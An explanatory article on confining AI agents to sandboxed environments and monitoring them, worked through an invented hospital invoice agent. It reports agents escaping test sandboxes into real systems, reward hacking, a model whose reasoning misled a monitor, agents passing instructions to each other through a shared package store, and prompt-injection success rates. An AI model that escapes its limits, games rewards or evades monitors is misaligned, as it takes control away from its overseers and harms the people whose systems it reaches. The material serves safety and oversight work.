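# Confining deployed AI agents to monitored environments, and who should supervise them

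## What confining and supervising an AI agent means

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. Because an agent takes actions as well as producing text, its mistakes can move money, delete records or disrupt other people's systems. In 2026, agents reached outside systems while their developers were supervising them. Some proposals would therefore confine an agent to a defined environment and name a person or body with the duty to monitor it there and the power to stop it.

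### How an agent is built

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the software, called scaffolding, that usually connects the model to the outside world. The scaffolding gives the model instructions and information, converts its output into commands that a browser or database can execute, and returns the results so that the model can produce the next step. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck.

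People don't agree on where to draw the line between agents and other software. Toner's group suggests treating the difference as a matter of degree, judged by how complex a system's goals are, how open-ended its surroundings are, how far it makes and revises its own plan, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. An agent with a browser and a company e-mail account faces far more possible situations than a chess program, which plans its own moves but only on a board of 64 squares.

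A hospital's finance office might use an agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads the suppliers' e-mails, checks each invoice against the hospital's ledger, and pays the invoices that match, up to a limit. Invoices above the limit go to a member of staff. The AI company that trained the model behind the agent is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the agent in its own operations. A software vendor often stands between the two, and some writers call that vendor the deployer, but here the word means the organisation whose work the agent does.

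The hospital is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a step that should wait for human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, also includes a procurement agent that can approve payments.

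### Why nobody can specify or test an agent completely

A conventional invoice program follows rules that its programmer can read, such as paying an invoice if the amount matches the order. An AI developer instead trains a model on a vast amount of text and then on practice tasks, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make outputs that score well more likely. This gives the model a set of tendencies, but no list of rules that an inspector could check line by line.

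The score itself can also leave out part of what people want. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. The system can then learn behaviour that is optimal for the task as its designers specified it but not for what people wanted. The paper's example is a social network, where an algorithm can maximise the time that users spend on the site, although they presumably came for something of value to them. The six cyber agencies give an example closer to office work, in which an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. In the hospital, an agent whose training rewarded clearing invoices quickly might pay doubtful ones, because paying an invoice clears it.

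Testing before release catches many such faults, but it can miss rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the hospital's agent mishandles one invoice in 10,000. A trial on 500 invoices has about a 5% chance of exposing the fault. Over 50,000 invoices, the chance of at least one failure is above 99%, and the hospital should expect about five failures.

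Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even where the model's answer was harmless, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse cases. But the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. A hospital cannot count on that, because suppliers change their bank details, new suppliers write in unfamiliar formats, and fraudsters design e-mails that no test contained.

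A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to get around this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by using real conversations. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, counted the misbehaviour, and compared the count with what happened after release. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change in 92% of the cases where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for an older test built from deliberately difficult prompts.

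One forecast in the same study was far too low. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by a route the designers did not intend). The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live environment, which they think engineering can fix. But agents depend on live tools much more than a chat does, so this kind of error matters more for them. The researchers report early success in simulating tools for agents too, and such forecasts may become good enough to help a supervisor decide what to look for, but the supervisor is still necessary for now.

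The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some failures, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. IMDA recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring because an organisation cannot test every outcome beforehand. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), verification becomes harder and human oversight more necessary as agents gain autonomy and pursue more complex goals.

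### Where it acts, how somebody watches, and who can stop it

An organisation can limit what an agent is able to reach even if it cannot predict everything the agent will do. An agent's operating environment is the systems, data, networks, tools and people it can reach. Confinement means limiting the agent to a defined operating environment through controls outside the model, such as account permissions or a network that blocks unlisted addresses. Giving the hospital's agent an account with no access to the payroll system confines it, whereas a written instruction to stay out of payroll does not, because the model may fail to follow it.

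The definition should include people because an agent can act through them. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), Yonadav Shavit, then on OpenAI's policy planning team, describes an agent that has no purchasing tool but can email someone and ask them to make the purchase.

Monitoring means recording and checking what an agent does inside the boundary, during the run or afterwards. For the hospital, this might be a log of every e-mail the agent opened, every ledger entry it looked up and every payment it sent. A person or program would then review the log. The supervisor is the person or body that must watch the agent, has the authority to stop it, and is answerable for acting on what the log shows.

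Official guidance and assessments make similar divisions. IMDA's framework has separate parts on bounding an agent's risks, making humans accountable, technical controls (including monitoring), and the people who use the agent. IMDA kept this structure in its May 2026 update, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise has separate criteria for limits on permissions and tools, human oversight or takeover, the allocation of responsibility, and published records of agent behaviour.

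The separation matters because an organisation can get one decision right and still have no working control. Suppose the hospital confines its agent to one mailbox, the ledger and the payment system, but nobody supervises it. A fraudster can keep collecting money by sending convincing invoices below the limit, because every payment falls within the agent's permissions. The six cyber agencies describe a worse case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. A tighter boundary would have reduced the damage, but approving payments was part of the agent's job, so only somebody checking the payments could have spotted the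 wrong ones.

Monitoring an agent without the power to halt it can record harm but not stop it. For example, a program may flag a strange run of payments at the hospital, but the clerk who receives the alert can't stop them without the power to suspend the agent. Speed makes this worse, because an agent can work faster than people can follow. Halting an agent is also difficult. Shavit notes that it may have started other agents, which must stop too, and that it may leave a task half done; if it is shut down after inviting two of five people to a meeting, something has to tell those two that the meeting is off. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act because its rules on human oversight assume that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

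A finance director might have full authority to switch the agent off but see only monthly totals, which leaves her no way of knowing when to use that authority. The cyber agencies describe this problem in a payment-approval system where one agent plans, another retrieves information and another executes. When a payment goes wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to establish which component caused the error or who should answer for it. Giving the overseer every record does not solve the problem, because agent logs are long and repetitive. Shavit warns that people who must approve too many actions in too little time start to rubber-stamp them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents actively harm people's ability to oversee them. Having a designated overseer is therefore weak evidence that an organisation controls its agents.

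### The candidate supervisors

Shavit gives an example of what can go wrong when no supervisor is named. A user asks an assistant to order a California roll from a local Japanese restaurant, and it buys a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket from California to Japan. The developer could have trained the model to ask when it was unsure, the company running the assistant could have required confirmation before any purchase, and the user could have withheld the credit card. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and nobody has much reason to fix the fault. Shavit proposes settling in advance what each party must do.

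There are four main candidates for supervising a confined agent. The developer knows the model best and can retrain or withdraw it. The deployer knows what the work should look like and controls the accounts the agent acts through. An outside evaluator, such as a research institute or an audit firm, assesses a developer's models or practices. A public authority, such as a regulator, can have legal powers that private bodies lack to demand information and order changes.

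Whoever supervises an agent, software will do much of the monitoring. Shavit regards automatic monitoring, in which one AI system checks another, as in many ways the most promising of the seven practices he discusses, but he also asks who monitors the monitor, since the same trick may fool two similar models. A software monitor is always operated on behalf of one of the four candidates, because somebody has to choose it, set its alert threshold, receive the alerts and decide whether to act on them. If the hospital's monitor comes from the developer and sends its alerts to the developer, the developer is doing that part of the supervising, even though the payments are the hospital's.

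### Testing, internal deployment and public deployment

Who supervises an agent also depends on whether it is being tested, deployed internally or deployed publicly. In testing, a developer or an evaluator runs the agent on set tasks, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own agents inside the company, often before any public release, so the developer is also the deployer. In public deployment, outside customers such as the hospital use the agent.

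Rules for products on the market may not cover an agent that is not yet for sale. After a public release, customers and independent researchers can report what they see, but outsiders learn about tests and internal use mainly from what the developer publishes. A good record at one stage also does not carry over easily to another. Williams and colleagues based their main forecasts on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, excluding employees' conversations and OpenAI's coding product, and treated the company's internal use of agents as a separate and harder case. The model behind the hospital's agent may have spent months in tests and on the developer's own network before the hospital connected it to a ledger. At each stage it had access to different tools and data, and different people monitored it.

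## How an agent's operating environment is limited

The controls that confine an agent, such as the account permissions that keep the hospital's invoice agent out of payroll, differ in what they block and who can change them. A supervisor needs to know both for every control.

### Instructions and controls

In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates defences that act on the model from those that act on its surroundings. Instructions, training and classifiers (programs that sort requests or actions into safe and suspicious) change what an agent tends to do, while account permissions, network filters and isolated machines change what it can do.

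A model's own defences can be good but incomplete. In a benchmark of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a task that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detect departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. A network rule that blocks the transfer works regardless of who requested it.

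Controls outside the model also vary in strength. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open framework from March 2026, rates them from 0 to 4. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, illustrates the scale with examples for each part of a sandbox, including the network.

| Score | Who can get around the control | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, because no control exists | The agent can contact any address |
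| 1 | The agent, by ignoring it or switching it off | A setting asks programs to send their traffic through a filter |
| 2 | The operator, but not the agent from inside | A separate program intercepts and filters all traffic |
| 3 | Nobody during the session, including the operator | The core of the operating system blocks the traffic |
| 4 | Nobody, because there is nothing to get around | The machine has no network connection |

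The guide gives an instruction to the model a score of at most 1. It gives a list of forbidden commands the same maximum, because an agent can often get the same result with a different command. It also caps a control's score at 1 if the agent can trigger an override, however sophisticated the rest of the control is.

### The layers of the boundary

The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: computing isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions, and the record of what the agent did. The first six make up the boundary, and the record is part of monitoring. An agent that handles money also needs a spending limit, which the taxonomy leaves out.

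Computing isolation separates the agent's programs from the host machine. A container gives the agent its own view of files and running programs but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives the agent fewer ways to attack the host. The host's administrator can change or remove this isolation. An agent that breaks out of the container or virtual machine also defeats every control running inside it, but a control on another machine, such as an external password store, can keep working.

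Limits on files determine what the agent can read, change and delete. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, the user picks a folder and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A company's administrators can restrict which folders users may pick. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats it as mandatory to block coding agents from writing outside their working folder. It also treats it as mandatory to block them from writing to configuration files anywhere, because programs outside the sandbox often act on what those files contain.

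Network limits determine which addresses an agent can contact. The usual advice is to block every address except those on an approved list. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a guide to a popular open-source agent from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls this the most underrated control for agent safety, because an agent that can reach the open internet can also send data there. The network administrator maintains the list, and each entry can permit more than it seems to. Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave Claude Cowork through an approved address, even though the filter was working as designed. Its engineers now treat approving an address as permitting every function available there.

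The credentials layer covers passwords, keys and other secrets. The strongest arrangement keeps them out of the sandbox. When the invoice agent requests a ledger entry, a separate program adds the password to the request on its way out, so the agent never holds the password and cannot leak it. The scoring guide gives no credit here for encrypting stored passwords, because encryption doesn't protect them from an agent that receives them in readable form. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task. Whoever manages the organisation's accounts can issue, narrow or revoke these credentials.

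An agent can still misuse access that it legitimately holds. CoSAI describes a consumer's agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. Its permissions limited which functions it could call but not whose reservations it could change, so isolating it would not have helped. Limits on permitted actions address this by tying each permission to a particular person, action, object and condition. The hospital's payment system might let the agent pay a listed supplier only if the invoice matches an order, and refuse all other requests. The owner of that system sets the rule. Octopus Deploy's *Sandboxing AI Agents*, from a vendor of deployment software, argues that the word "sandbox" means little for an agent with one narrow business task, because it acts only through a few tools, which the organisation can secure like any other web service. That is a fair description of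 the invoice agent, as long as it cannot also write and run its own programs.

Resource limits cap the processor time, memory, disk space and running time that an agent can use. They stop a runaway program from disabling the host, and the host's administrator should set them from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them. The scoring guide excludes billing quotas because it treats them as business controls. For the hospital, though, spending limits matter more than memory limits, and a limit on each invoice does not cap the total. Suppose the agent can pay up to $2,000 per invoice and handles 300 invoices a day. It could send up to $600,000 a day to the wrong accounts without breaking the limit. If *L* is the limit per invoice, *n* the number of invoices a day, *C* a daily cap and *T* the number of days until somebody notices, the largest possible loss is *T* × min(*nL*, *C*).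 With a daily cap of $100,000, the hospital can lose at most $100,000 if somebody checks every evening, or $300,000 if nobody checks for three days.

Strength in one layer does not make up for weakness in another. None of the 26 products scored in the taxonomy covers all seven layers. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in the cloud, scores 4 for computing isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them freely. The taxonomy's author thinks the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords, gives a false sense of security. He recommends combining products, using the one that scores highest at each layer. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes the security company's similar approach, which has seven independent layers of control, each designed on the assumption that others may fail.

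There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. The author labels the first version as pending community review. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells software development environments, points out that nearly all the scores come from reading documentation rather than testing the products. He also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as cutting off the agent or replacing its credentials. Even a mechanism with a high score may have flaws in its code, because the score describes only the type of mechanism.

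### What automated driving offers

Permissions list what an agent may access, but not the conditions under which there is reason to trust its work. Automated driving has the most developed way of stating those conditions, the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including geography, weather, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic.

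The first United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, in force since 2021, limit the conditions in which a car can drive itself. They initially allowed it at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Regulators later raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. The car must detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions and alert the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop with as little risk as possible.

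The hospital could write a similar statement for its invoice agent. The agent might process only invoices in English, from suppliers the hospital has paid before, with bank details that have not changed for 90 days, and only on days when the ledger is up to date. Outside those conditions, it would leave the invoice unpaid and pass it to staff. Testers would then know what range of conditions to test, and a supervisor could tell whether the agent is working within that range. Unlike a list of permissions, the statement also forces the hospital to decide in advance what the agent should do when the conditions are not met.

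Other parts of the idea apply poorly to agents. A car can measure its speed and detect heavy rain, but an agent has no comparable sensor for whether an invoice is genuine. A fraudster who learns that the hospital trusts familiar suppliers will imitate one, whereas rain does not adapt to a car's weaknesses. A vendor can change the ledger software overnight, while most roads stay the same for years. Stopping is also harder, because an agent may have sent a payment but not yet recorded it, and the next run could pay the same invoice again.

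The ODD also leaves much of the checking to the driving system itself. If a software agent's model did its own checking, the ODD would be just another instruction to the model, so a separate program should check every condition it can, such as the age of the bank details, and withhold the payment if any condition fails.

### A specification for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) specifies how to confine a much more dangerous kind of agent. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had reached real systems from a misconfigured test environment run by a partner. In August, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

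By default, a cyber evaluation must now run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox can connect only to the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this configuration before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope.

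Before a series of runs, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester must also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it, some of which are not allowed.

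Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the models had been told that they did not have internet access, which was false. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured and only the agent's own restraint can keep it within the limits, but a claim would then misinform the agent. Anthropic therefore uses instructions as a backup to the enforced limits.

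The practices apply in full to partners who run cyber evaluations with their own sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. They do not cover customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, so they would not bind the hospital. But the hospital could adopt the easiest one now. Each morning before the agent starts, a short script could try to reach a forbidden address and open the payroll system, and keep the agent switched off if either attempt succeeds. CoSAI recommends this kind of check before any agent runs, reasoning that security controls need tests just as software does.

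### What the limits cost the hospital

Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. A plausible boundary for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Layer | Limit | Who can change it | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A virtual machine that resets every night | IT department | The agent's working notes from earlier days |
| Files | Read-only access to the invoice folder | IT department | Automatic filing and correction of documents |
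| Network | Ledger, mailbox, payment system and the model only | Network administrator | Checks of suppliers' websites and company registers |
| Credentials | Passwords stay outside the virtual machine | Account administrator | Quick connection of new systems |
| Actions | Payments to existing suppliers only; no changes to bank details | Owner of the payment system | Same-day payment of new suppliers |
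| Spending | $2,000 per invoice and $100,000 a day | Finance director | Automatic payment of large invoices and on busy days |
| Time | Office hours; access expires each evening | Account administrator | Work at night and at weekends |

Making new suppliers wait a day probably does the hospital little harm. The network limit causes more trouble, because the agent cannot look up a supplier when an invoice seems doubtful, as a person would.

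The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that no sandbox removes this trade-off. An organisation can only choose what it is willing to let an agent access, and therefore what it is willing to lose. It applies a test by the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with outsiders. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads strangers' e-mails, sees the hospital's accounts and can reply to suppliers. Stopping it from sending e-mail would remove the third, but staff would then have to write every query about a missing order number. The hospital could instead let the agent choose from a few fixed replies, which would preserve most of the benefit.

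Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product didn't work. The engineers later moved the part that plans and talks to the user out of the virtual machine, and kept only the execution of the agent's code inside it. They judged the loss of security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limited what that code could reach.

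A tight boundary can also reduce the work of supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user's permission before each risky step. Users approved about 93% of these requests, which fits Shavit's warning about rubber-stamping. When the company added a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside a folder with the network off by default, requests fell by 84%. When a limit holds without anyone checking, an organisation can save its staff's attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's engineers suggest matching the strength of isolation to what the user can judge, because a programmer can often assess a command before approving it but a clerk in a finance office should not have to.

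### Whether sandboxing is enough

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Specialists disagree about what this means for confining agents.

Many of them blame poor construction. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted on Simon Willison's blog, believes that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable attack software around it, could have done something similar in most networks. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such an escape was possible and did not take basic measures to prevent it. Coder's chief executive argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the incident. But when he tried to score OpenAI's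 test environment with the taxonomy, he found that OpenAI had published too little about most of the layers. His conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on guesswork, and his company sells products in this area.

Anthropic's experience with its own products gives this view some support. Its engineers report that the standard isolation software held up in every product they describe, while components they built themselves had flaws.

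Evidence also suggests that good standard parts will not be enough. Trail of Bits, a security company, examined whether a virtual machine could contain GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills. It concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such an agent, because it has too many features in which an attacker might find a flaw (quoted in Schneier, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's report, which concerns products in ordinary use, since an invoice agent is unlikely to attack its own virtual machine. Still, the same virtual machine offers less protection each time a vendor replaces the model inside it with a more capable one. Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says that sandboxes need strengthening, and that his group has published designs for new hardware and software to make escapes harder (Harvard Gazette, *When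 AI goes rogue*, 2026).

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will require investment as they become more capable. This middle position fits the evidence better than either of the simpler views, because a preventable failure in July 2026 is little evidence of whether the same precautions would work against the models of 2027.

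Agents can influence each other through approved channels without breaking out of their sandboxes, so stronger sandboxes would not solve this problem. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), describes a case in which OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but could all use a shared store of software packages. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green points out that the agents left instructions for each other there, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A harmful instruction could spread in the same way between people's personal agents through e-mail or shared documents. Green notes that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but that nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

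If Green is right, the boundary has to include every system that trusts what the agent writes. Several narrower warnings support the same conclusion. NVIDIA has its rule about configuration files because other programs follow them. Anthropic warns that one agent may trust another agent's summary more than the raw material behind it, and that an instruction planted in an agent's stored memory can return every time the agent starts. At the hospital, the invoice agent might copy a sentence from a supplier's e-mail into a ledger note. A second agent that prepares the monthly accounts, and that may have permissions the hospital withheld from the first, might then read the note and act on it.

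Such a boundary has no natural end, because accountants, auditors and other companies' software all read the ledger, and the hospital cannot confine them all. It can still reduce the danger by limiting the authority it passes on and the content of its records. CoSAI recommends that when one agent hands work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had, so that a hijacked recipient can do little extra harm. Anthropic mentions having an agent that reads untrusted material return structured facts instead of free text. A ledger entry that holds only a supplier number, an amount and a date can hardly hide an instruction, but the agent cannot use it to explain why it paid a disputed invoice.

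## How a confined agent is monitored

If the hospital lets its invoice agent write its own replies to suppliers, permissions cannot stop the agent from emailing one supplier the bank details of all the others. To prevent that, a person or a program has to check each message.

### The path of one action

Suppose a supplier asks which bank account the hospital has on file, and the agent prepares a reply with the entire supplier list attached. Before the mail server sends the reply, a monitoring program records its recipient, attachment and time, the message that prompted it and the permission that covers it. The program should keep this record on a machine that the agent cannot reach, because otherwise the agent could erase its mistakes from the record.

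The next step is to sort actions by how much damage they could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's programming agent does this in "auto mode", which replaces most of the user's approvals with automatic checks. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because the user can review and undo those edits. A classifier checks almost everything else, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A similar system at the hospital would let the agent look up an order without a check, but would check an e-mail before the agent could send it.

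The classifier is a language model. It first answers only yes or no to whether an action should be blocked, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it examines the action again, reasoning step by step. It applies more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal data outside or disabling logs. It also checks whether the user authorised the specific action, since being related to the user's goal is not enough. For example, a request to answer suppliers' questions does not authorise sending out the supplier list.

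If the classifier blocks the e-mail, the agent receives the reason and can try again, perhaps with only that supplier's details. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If no user is present, the system shuts the agent down instead.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted something dangerous. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

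The last step is to store flagged traffic, whether or not blocking is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting that switched off blocking also switched off the recording of flagged traffic, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

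### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

Checking an agent's actions before they run can prevent harm that a later review could only limit. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some of its high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to track a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise.

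Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests, which gave the company a chance to compare several monitors on real misbehaviour. As part of an assessment published in September 2026, it ran the monitors over the transcripts of three of these incidents. They included the cyber classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop customers from misusing its public models, and an after-the-fact monitor that reviews the company's internal use of agents, mainly to detect sabotage.

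| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, live | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, live | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

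The cyber classifiers did best partly because they react to any hacking exercise, even legitimate ones, which is why Anthropic leaves them off in cyber evaluations. The new live classifier also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it in response to these incidents, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle other kinds of failure.

The results for the after-the-fact monitor bear on the difficult choice of whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Reasoning had the opposite effect with the research model, whose actions alone raised no flags. The monitor caught that incident only because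 the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where information came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Anthropic regards monitors that read the reasoning and monitors that ignore it as complementary, and the incidents support running both, since each caught something the other missed.

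Live blocking checks one action at a time, so it can miss a pattern that only many actions reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. At the hospital, one payment of $1,900 to a familiar supplier looks normal, but eleven such payments in a week, each just below the $2,000 limit, do not. Detecting this requires stored records and a program that compares them. Bank transfers are hard to recover, however, so the hospital needs live checks on payments as well as a daily review for such patterns.

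### Scale and false alarms

Software has to do most of the monitoring because agents produce far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts before making its July disclosures. After those disclosures, it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from its security testing team, other evaluations, training environments and subordinate agents.

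The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

If a person had spent two minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts, the second stage would have taken about 307,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people. At that rate, reading all 481 million would have taken about 16 million hours. Two minutes is a low estimate, since the runs behind the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

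The clean result is reassuring only if the scan rarely misses anything. The scan found four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it rarely does, but four incidents are a small test. Its second stage also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and Mythos 5's reasoning had misled another Claude model that Anthropic used as an after-the-fact monitor.

Because real misbehaviour is rare, many of a monitor's flags may be false alarms. Let *b* be the share of actions that are bad, *d* the share of bad actions that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged actions that are bad is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

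Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, it would flag 99 of the 100 bad ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The table compares this with other assumptions, including the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode (83% detection and 0.4% false alarms).

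| Bad actions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83% | 0.4% | About 1 in 480 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 0.4% | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.001% | About 1 in 2 |

When bad actions are this rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than raising the detection rate from 83% to 99%. But a stricter standard for flagging usually means missing more bad actions, as happened when Anthropic added its second stage.

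Longer tasks are more likely to trigger false alarms. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, and the errors are independent, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions will include at least one mistaken block. This is why auto mode lets the agent try another approach after a block instead of ending the session. But a monitor also has many chances to detect an attack that takes hours, while it may have only one chance to detect a fraudulent invoice.

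The hospital's numbers are much smaller. With 300 invoices a day, one bad invoice in 10,000 and the 99% monitor, a clerk would receive about three false alarms a day and a real one roughly once a month. She has time to check them all, but with about a hundred false alarms for each real one, she may stop expecting to find anything.

### What human reviewers catch

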